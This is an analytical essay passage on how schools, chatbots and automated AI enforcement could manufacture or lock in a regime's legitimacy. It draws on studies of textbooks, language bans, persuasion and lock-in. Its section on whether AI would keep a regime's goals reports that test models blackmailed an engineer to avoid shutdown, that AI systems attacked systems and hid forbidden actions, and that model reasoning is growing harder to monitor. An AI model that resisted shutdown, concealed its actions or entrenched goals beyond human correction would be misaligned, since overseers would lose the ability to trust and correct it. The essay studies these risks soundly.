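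The comparison can't separate the effect of propaganda from the effect of being used to state services. It also concerns services the regime did provide, whereas the Leipzig surveys showed that the regime failed to persuade its young people of its doctrine. East Germany seems to have shaped what its citizens expected from a government without convincing them that the SED should govern them.

### China's new textbooks

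*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of teaching materials. Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. The government wanted the textbooks to shape students' political views. Within a province, students who started high school the year before the change used the old books, and those who started a year later used the new ones.

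The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, from 29 provinces. They compared students from the same province who had used different textbooks, then subtracted any difference between the same year groups in provinces where the textbooks had not changed. This removes lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes from one year group to the next.

Students who had used the new books, some of whom had left school four years earlier, trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained markets. These shifts were around 10–20% of a standard deviation, which would move about 4 to 8 in every hundred students from one side to the other on an evenly divided question. The researchers also estimated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who adopted a view because of the books, among those who would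 not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions.

Students may have learned which answers were safe, but several details count against this as the main explanation. The survey was confidential, and more students rated their trust in the police at 2 out of 5 than at 5. Trust in banks and non-governmental organisations did not rise, so the books had not simply taught students to sound positive.

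Other parts of the reform failed. The new books did not significantly strengthen students' national identity or change their political activity. They were also meant to increase concern for the environment, but students' attitudes moved slightly in the other direction. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another of the government's goals.

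The effects could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Peking University students are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. A more basic limitation is that the same government approved both the old and new textbooks, so the study measures only what the new ones added. The effect of the whole school system could be much larger.

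An 8% persuasion rate would do little by itself to close a wide gap. If half of each cohort would otherwise reject the political system, the new books would reduce that share to 46%. After twenty years, about a third of adults would have used the books, so rejection among all adults would be just over one percentage point lower. Opinion in both East Germany and Iran shifted much more than that in a single bad year.

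### When schools provoke a backlash

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, many Americans turned against their German-speaking neighbours, and some states banned German from elementary schools. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) studied Ohio and Indiana, whose laws singled out German, and neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which passed no such laws. Using census and army records from both sides of the state borders, she compared children who were at school during the ban with older ones.

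The ban strengthened the German identity of German immigrants' children. It made them 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a change equivalent to choosing Adelbert over Ted.

The backlash was greater in counties where Germans were a smaller minority, as Bisin and Verdier's model predicts. It was also greater where more people belonged to the Lutheran church, which ran many German-language schools. Among children with only one German parent, it was weaker or reversed. Families therefore seem to have resisted most where they had a strong identity to protect and a church to help them. In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) offered figures on Sunday-school attendance and church services in German as direct evidence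 that communities made up for what schools had stopped teaching.

The earlier example can reproduce this result. Suppose the state again controls a quarter of outside influence, but its campaign offends dissenting parents so much that the strength of their feeling rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Loyalty then falls from 80% to 74% in one generation, slightly below the 75% it would have reached if the state had left the schools alone.

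A backlash is not inevitable. The economists Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied how English-only school laws affected children from many immigrant groups. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of institutional economists, the laws had very little effect on whether children learned English, stayed at school or later served in the army. They did improve English literacy among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or spoke little English. An average across many groups could easily hide a strong reaction in one of them.

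Elsewhere, similar policies have worked. Fouka lists nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as places where language policy in schools made people more alike. In Catalonia, schools brought back Catalan after Franco's rule, and their pupils came to identify more strongly as Catalan. But those schools promoted the language of the region's majority, whereas the American laws suppressed a minority's. More schooling can have unintended effects even without a language ban. Fouka cites research in Kenya, where additional schooling under a nationalist curriculum made girls more politically alienated and, if anything, strengthened tribal identities.

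These studies are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that schools change opinions most easily on subjects that families care little about, or where lessons agree with what children learn at home. Few Chinese parents, for example, probably had firm views on how a textbook should define democracy. Schools are less successful when they attack an identity that parents value and can pass on in other ways. A secular or nationalist regime would therefore find it hardest to shape values among religious and ethnic minorities, who often have their own languages and places of worship, and sometimes their own schools.

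### Chatbots as teachers and advisers

A government that controlled the chatbots its citizens use could reach them far more often than a textbook does, and throughout their lives. In the model, this would increase the state's share of influence outside the family. The chatbots might also change adults' values, which are fixed in the model.

Chatbots can already change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its tailoring of arguments to the individual. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so an 8-point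 shift in opinion would become about 12 points at most. The persuasive models worked by giving people large amounts of relevant information, but the changes that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. A regime that controlled a capable model would therefore not need talented propagandists to write its arguments.

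Governments can gain that control by censoring or flooding the text that models learn from, or by regulating what companies allow models to answer. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that control over a model's later training would be especially valuable, because that training affects persuasiveness so much. But a rule about what chatbots may say isn't evidence that their users come to believe it.

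The experiments measure adults' opinions on particular issues, which are easier to change than basic values. If Inglehart was right that people form their values before adulthood, chatbots' effect on children matters more. No one can know the effect on children yet, because chatbots only came into wide use in late 2022 and nobody has grown up with one from infancy to adulthood.

Even an effect that fades within weeks could matter if people talk to chatbots regularly. Suppose each weekly conversation moves someone's opinion by one point, and half of any effect disappears after four weeks. The total effect would level off at about six points while the conversations continued and fall to about three a month after the last one. In practice, each repetition would probably add less than the one before. Such influence could keep a legitimacy gap narrow while the regime controlled the chatbots, without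 giving people values that would outlast that control. The East German preference for state provision, by contrast, outlasted the regime by decades.

A chatbot may also be less likely than a school to provoke a backlash. Parents can read a textbook and object to it, but they may never see their child's conversations. But parents who distrust the official chatbot could use a foreign one, if they can get access, or run one on their own computer. The state's influence would depend on how well it could block these alternatives, much as East Germany's control over news depended on who could watch West German television.

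AI might also hold values in place without any government intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. In its formal model, people and AI update their beliefs based on each other's. The paper proposes that the loop will reduce diversity and may lead a population to agree on something false. It also presents what it calls the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. It is still unknown how much people and models would counteract the loop by seeking out new ideas.

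If the loop is strong, it could slow cohort replacement, because young people would learn partly from models trained on what older cohorts wrote. But it would reinforce whatever people already believed. This could help a regime with broad support, but if most people already rejected the regime, their rejection might become harder to change. To turn the loop to its advantage, a regime would still have to control what the models learned.

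### Whether manufactured agreement is legitimacy

Suppose a regime's schools and chatbots convinced nearly everyone that it had the right to rule. If legitimacy is defined as a belief among the governed, the regime would be legitimate and the gap would be close to zero. Many people would feel that something was wrong with this conclusion.

One reply is that outside influences shape everyone's values. Democracies also teach children to respect their constitutions, and parents shape children who never chose them. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a belief, no government could be legitimate. It is also not obvious that a child who absorbs the prejudices of a village is freer than one who absorbs those of a ministry. People who sincerely accept their government may also live better than people who obey it out of fear.

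The objection is that such agreement cannot justify the regime, because the regime produced it. Madison's idea of tacit assent has a similar limit, because a person who has never heard a serious case against the government may know of no grounds for objecting, even if the law allows it.

The two sides disagree about whether the way people come to hold a belief affects its authority. A reasonable middle position is to ask whether people would keep the belief after learning how they acquired it and hearing the best arguments against it. Children taught to value free elections can usually pass this test, because their schools and newspapers also let them hear from critics. The *Knowing Is Disturbing* experiment in China suggests that support for a regime might fail the test if it depends on hiding the alternatives. But the test is hard to apply to a whole society, and it might also lead people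 raised in a democracy to abandon some of their beliefs.

The origin of a regime's support matters less for predicting whether the regime will last. A police officer who sincerely believes in the regime will carry out its orders, whatever taught him to believe in it. Successful indoctrination would therefore rule out most of the ways a regime can end through public opinion or officials' refusal to obey, though foreign pressure or a new leader's change of heart could still end it. If the founders' goals turned out to be harmful, they would also be harder to correct, because fewer people would be able to recognise the harm and people would report contentment in surveys.

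## What automated enforcement would change

A regime that cannot win over its young people can still try to outlast their opposition. Among the six cases, official goals gave way only where rulers changed, enforcers held back, or people protested or disobeyed in large numbers. Some researchers think AI could block nearly all of these routes to change, and for longer than any dynasty or party has lasted.

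### The case for lasting lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue in detail that people could use AGI to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

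An institution that automatically enforced fixed goals would have to preserve those goals exactly. Written constitutions do this poorly because they don't settle cases their authors never imagined. An AI could discuss the goals with the founders at length and later judge new cases as they would have done. Keeping several copies of the AI would protect it from damage. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of developing a particular error, the chance that a majority have it is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

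Carrying out the goals is harder, because an AI has to keep learning, which might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AI systems to an earlier, tested state, having other copies supervise them, and restarting the original AI to rule on difficult cases. A majority vote among copies helps only if their values drift in random directions. If the same new argument changes every copy, they will all agree on the wrong answer. The institution could then keep its systems away from that argument, or go further and stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

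The institution would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that it already has uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. In the extreme case, it could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If the price fell tenfold each decade, which is within the historical range they cite, a year's rental would cost about $880 after two decades. They doubt that the institution would need to watch people so closely.

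One reason earlier regimes did not last is that rulers age and die. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be right, because most dictators lose power in other ways, but where a party has removed the other threats, a leader's death is one of the few remaining chances for change.

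Social change can also bring down a regime by changing people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new values bring down a regime only if the people who hold them can gain enough power to challenge it, which they could not do against an institution that already controls nearly everything. On this account, the legitimacy gap could reach 100% without bringing down the institution.

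William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how automated enforcement might work. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and enforce it. The power designs all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and restarts the original to check that the working versions have not changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

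A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, so it would not need perfect stability from the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of failure shrinks at every stage. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling.

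Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, but they don't argue that anyone will choose it. They are confident that an institution could preserve its goals and defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing those goals. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will fix important features of the very long-term future, though he says he is not confident.

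In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky also finds lock-in plausible, but calls it one of the less developed parts of his argument about AI. He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters as causes of change much more easily than competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war. Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an unbeatable lead, if the great powers made a binding agreement to leave one another alone, or if defence became much easier than attack.

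Karnofsky's objection is especially serious for a single country. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about the stability of a society that stops changing, but a country that stopped research while its rivals continued would fall behind. None of the six regimes dominated the world, and outside pressure helped to change several of them. Moscow declined to rescue the East German government, for example, and better policing within East Germany would not have changed that decision.

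### Rulers and enforcers

If an AI held and enforced a regime's goals without taking orders from the leader, a new leader could not revise those goals. If the AI did take the leader's orders, each successor would inherit the power to instruct it. A reformer like Gorbachev could then change the country faster than Gorbachev did, because officials could no longer obstruct the reforms. To prevent successors from changing the AI's goals, the founding ruler would have to give up his own power to change them, and with it the chance to correct a mistake. Many rulers might refuse. Khomeini and the Chinese Communist Party both kept the freedom to set rules aside when it suited them.

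Current AI models can read a constitution and apply it to a case, but no state has given one final authority over its founding principles. An AI with that authority might not have saved Franco's principles, because the claim that they were unalterable conflicted with the amendment procedure. An AI that followed the procedure would probably have accepted the reform of 1976, while one that followed Franco's intentions would have rejected it. The designers of an automated constitution would have to find and settle such conflicts in advance.

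A ruler might instead avoid having a successor. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might also extend rulers' lives. Either would remove what MacAskill calls a natural brake on entrenched values.

Machines are closer to replacing some of the people who enforce the rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that security forces restrain the government they serve. If the government treats the population they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Fully automated forces would remove both restraints.

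Current systems automate detection and paperwork much more than force. A camera in Iran could trigger a warning text, and a health code in China could stop someone from boarding a train, but people still made the arrests, guarded the prisons and fired on crowds. A regime facing protests like those in Leipzig would still need human officers to act. But partial automation could make refusal less likely, because a ruler who needs 80 operators instead of 8,000 men can choose the most loyal.

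The staff who maintain the systems could also refuse to work or sabotage the equipment. They might have great power for a time, since a few engineers could disable a system that had replaced thousands of police officers. But a regime could pay them well, screen them carefully and divide the work so that no one person could shut everything down. Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI would eventually do the maintenance too.

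### Watching protest form

Better monitoring would let a government see dissent that citizens still could not see in one another. In Kuran's model, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others, called the person's threshold, have joined. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Protest spreads until nine of them have joined. A government that knew the thresholds could detain only the person with a threshold of 3. The protest would then stop at three people, because the next person needs four. Without that knowledge, the police would have to guess whom to detain or wait until the crowd was large.

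No present system can measure everyone's willingness to protest. Facial recognition, which seems to reduce protest in China, did not prevent the demonstrations of November 2022. Even if a regime knows everyone's threshold, a shock that affects everyone can still cause protest to spread. If a scandal lowered all the remaining thresholds in the example by one, the protest would spread again, to eight of the nine people still free.

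Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. The state could also use the same information to make concessions early. The SED leadership had such information in 1988 and ignored it, partly because officials who brought bad news risked their careers. An AI analyst would have no career to protect and might report more honestly, unless its makers had trained it to please the leadership. But rulers could ignore its reports too.

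### When people stop reporting each other

Mass non-compliance, unlike protest, does not require anyone to join a crowd. Each person breaks a rule in daily life, and the authorities may never find out unless someone tells them. In 2014 data on workplace fraud, tips first exposed 42.2% of cases, while law enforcement first detected only 2.2%. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson cite these figures to motivate a model of laws that conflict with social norms.

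In Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, each person has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, from 0 to 1. She chooses how much of it to do and then meets a random partner, for example in business. Her payoff is:

payoff = −a × (own behaviour − preferred behaviour)² − (1 − a) × (own behaviour − partner's behaviour)² − harm from others − expected fine

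The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about her own preference compared with fitting in. The law sets a maximum level of the behaviour. The authorities sometimes detect a breach themselves. When they don't, a law-abiding partner will report it, because this forces the offender's behaviour down to the legal limit, which reduces both the harm and the mismatch. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation could expose her too. The chance that the authorities catch an offender is therefore:

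chance of detection = direct detection rate + (1 − direct detection rate) × share of people who obey

The table compares authorities who detect 10% of breaches themselves with ones who use machines to detect 80%.

| Share of people who obey the law | Chance of detection when authorities detect 10% directly | Chance of detection when machines detect 80% directly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 98% |
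| 50% | 55% | 90% |
| 10% | 19% | 82% |

When detection depends mostly on informants, breaking the law becomes safer as more people do it, because fewer people report it. The same law and the same fine can therefore lead to full obedience or to widespread law-breaking, depending on what people expect of others. A stricter law can increase law-breaking by turning more people into offenders, who no longer report anyone. Higher fines reduce the number of offenders, but the remaining offenders commit more serious violations because they now expect to meet more extreme partners.

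The French ban on duelling shows how weak such a law can be. Louis XIII outlawed duels in 1626, and he and his successor, Louis XIV, had officers executed for taking part. But during the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, French officers fought some 10,000 duels, with more than 4,000 deaths, according to a historian whom Acemoglu and Jackson cite in a 2014 draft. The authorities saw few duels and depended on reports from participants and bystanders, many of whom accepted the custom.

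In a version of the model with successive generations, a sudden, severe tightening of the law leads everyone in the next generation to break it. Older people do not report the young, because forcing them to obey would create a large mismatch between their behaviour and that of the old. Some law-breaking then persists. Tightening the law in small steps can lead to the same strict law with full obedience, because each generation has to change only a little. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which spread gradually through public places and offices and changed social norms along the way.

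When a law stays fixed while society changes, each new cohort may want to go further beyond its limit, until most people break it and few will report anyone. Iran's headscarf rule had come close to this point by 2023, when few people were willing to interfere with women who broke it.

Machines that detect breaches directly would weaken this process. In the table, even if obedience falls from 90% to 10%, an offender's chance of escaping rises only from 2% to 18%. Acemoglu and Jackson also show that a large enough rise in direct detection rules out the outcome in which law-breaking is widespread. The sharp contrast they find between sudden and gradual change depends on a low rate of direct detection and on people caring a great deal about fitting in.

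A regime with automated detection could therefore introduce unpopular rules more quickly. It would also lose less by criminalizing much of the population. In another version of the model, harsh laws against minor offences discourage people from reporting serious crimes, because they have something to hide. Police who no longer needed tips could ignore the drop in reporting.

But cameras work best on visible acts in public. They are much less useful against contraception or conversations at home, unless the state also monitors homes and phones. The model also assumes that the authorities can punish everyone they catch, no matter how many there are.

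### Cheap detection, costly punishment

Suppose a country has 10 million adults and a machine that identifies everyone who breaks a certain rule, at almost no cost. The state fines each offender $200 once a year. Anyone who refuses to pay goes to prison for three months, which costs the state $3,000 and the economy $4,000 in lost work. The table shows what happens as more people break the rule and refuse the fine.

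| | 1% break the rule, 5% of them refuse to pay | 40% break the rule, 5% of them refuse to pay | 40% break the rule, half of them refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100,000 | 4 million | 4 million |
| Fines collected | $19 million | $760 million | $400 million |
| People sent to prison in a year | 5,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Average number in prison | 1,250 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of prison and lost work | $35 million | $1.4 billion | $14 billion |

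Detection costs almost nothing in all three cases, but in the last one the state has to keep one adult in twenty in prison. If it has only 50,000 prison places, it cannot carry out its threat, and people who realise this have less reason to pay. Mass non-compliance then becomes a problem again, with people refusing to accept punishment instead of trying to avoid detection.

The regime would spend very little if the threat worked. When punishment looks certain, most people may obey, and the prisons stay nearly empty. Good records could make the threat convincing even when prison places are limited. Suppose the regime has 50,000 places and announces that it will fill them with people who refuse to pay, starting with the lowest identity numbers. The 50,000 offenders with the lowest numbers pay because they know they would be first. The next 50,000 realize that they are now first in line, so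 they pay too, and so on. Real people would not follow this reasoning through eighty steps, but a government could get a similar result by enforcing the rule one district at a time. A regime that relies on patrols to catch people at random cannot make such a precise threat.

Automated penalties can also replace prison. A state could block people's bank accounts or ban them from public transport at almost no administrative cost. But people who cannot travel or pay for things will find it hard to work, so penalizing 40% of adults this way could ruin the economy, even though penalizing a few thousand dissidents would hardly affect it. The main limit on punishing a large part of the population would then be the state's economic dependence on them.

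### When a state no longer needs people's work

Even brutal governments depend on people to produce goods, pay taxes, fight wars and raise the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive, though people rarely notice it because they have never seen a state without it. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they write, autocrats' investment in education contributed substantially to the change to democracy two generations later.

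If AI did most of the work, governments could tax the profits from AI instead of people's wages and would have less reason to educate anyone. Strikes would also become weaker. Kulveit and colleagues reported that labour's share of the American economy had stayed at around 60% for over a century. As a rough guide, if half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by 30% if labour contributed 60% of it, but by only 5% if labour contributed 10%.

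Emigration and low birth rates would also put less pressure on rulers. When thousands of young workers left East Germany in 1989, they damaged an economy that needed them. A state with enough AI workers could let its critics leave, and perhaps encourage them to. It could also accept a shrinking population instead of persuading women to have more children. Imprisoning half a million people, as in the example, would still cost money and do them great harm, but the loss of their labor would do little to deter the state.

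States that live on oil income give some idea of what to expect. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, warns that governments funded by AI could also lose their reason to look after people, and urges them to pass the tax before that happens. It overstates the parallel by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil income to pay for public jobs, health care and subsidies. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Rulers have more freedom when their income does not depend on citizens, but they have used that freedom in different ways.

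This loss of influence is still mostly a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cause unrest or leave companies with too few customers, and either might slow AI development. People would also have considerable influence in the early stages, while their work still mattered, and could demand legal limits on automated enforcement or a share in the ownership of AI. They might not use that influence in time if prices were falling and the economy seemed to be thriving.

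### Whether AI would keep the goals

All these scenarios assume that AI would apply the founders' goals correctly in situations nobody foresaw. Current training methods do not reliably achieve this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested some of these methods on older versions of the company's Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

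Researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to the one in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement with far less text by training a model on a quite different task, advising people on their own ethical dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader set of tests, whereas training on cases like the original test had little effect on behaviour outside it. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

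Other results are mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

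A regime could not safely rely on training an AI with a long list of approved decisions if the AI learns only a narrow lesson from them. Teaching it the reasons behind the rules seems to work better, but those reasons can also count against a rule. An AI that learned that state ownership exists to benefit workers might recommend ending it if workers became poorer. Like Gorbachev, it might change the system to try to save it. No experiment has tested this possibility, but it suggests a regime may have to choose between an AI that applies its rules badly in new situations and one that might revise them.

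Checking an AI's loyalty may also become harder. Finnveden and colleagues rely heavily on inspecting how systems reason. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Both companies are trying to solve this by examining models' internal activity directly, so lasting control may still be possible.

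Companies also keep replacing their models, and each new one may have somewhat different values, like a new cohort of officials. A regime could keep an old model as its final judge, but might then struggle to supervise newer and more capable ones. If it failed to control them, its people might end up living under an AI with goals that neither they nor the founders had chosen, rather than regaining any influence.

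### Expiry dates, votes and protected rights

Automated enforcement can leave a society free to change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist revolution and still let people change its rules by voting. They think it might be good to make some institutions resistant to all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill suggests that countries could use AI to enforce treaties for a limited time.

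Legislators could put an expiry date on the power to enforce a rule by machine. Madison objected to Jefferson's expiry rule because a failed renewal could leave a country without laws or a government. Letting only the automated enforcement lapse would avoid most of that danger. The law would remain, but police officers and courts would have to apply it, and their discretion would again help protect the public. However, officials can be corrupt or treat some groups more harshly than others, and a well-designed machine might be fairer.

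Scheduled votes would give later cohorts a more direct say. In the earlier example of cohort replacement, a founding rule lost majority support after 36 years. People could then repeal it in year 40 if votes were held every ten years, and in year 38 if they were held every nineteen. Frequent votes would follow opinion more closely, but a brief panic could also sway the result. Requiring two votes some years apart would reduce that risk. Sweden's parliament, for example, must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between.

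These votes would mean little if the enforcement system could see how people voted, or if the government controlled everything they heard beforehand. A secret ballot, independent news and the freedom to organise would need stronger protection than ordinary rules get. A majority that abolishes elections takes the choice away from every later cohort, so there is a good case for making elections very hard to abolish. Minorities also need rights that a temporary majority cannot remove. Karnofsky generally finds lock-in frightening but allows that locking in human rights protections could be good.

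Even these protections would need a way to be revised. People may come to disagree about who should vote or what freedom of speech covers, and an AI with a permanent interpretation of either could block changes that nearly everyone wanted. A slow amendment procedure, with human judges to settle disputes in the meantime, would let later generations correct the founders' mistakes.

A fixed-goal regime has little reason to adopt expiry dates or scheduled votes, because its rulers want to prevent revision. They are more realistic for democracies that are starting to automate enforcement, while the officials and voters who must approve the systems can still refuse them.
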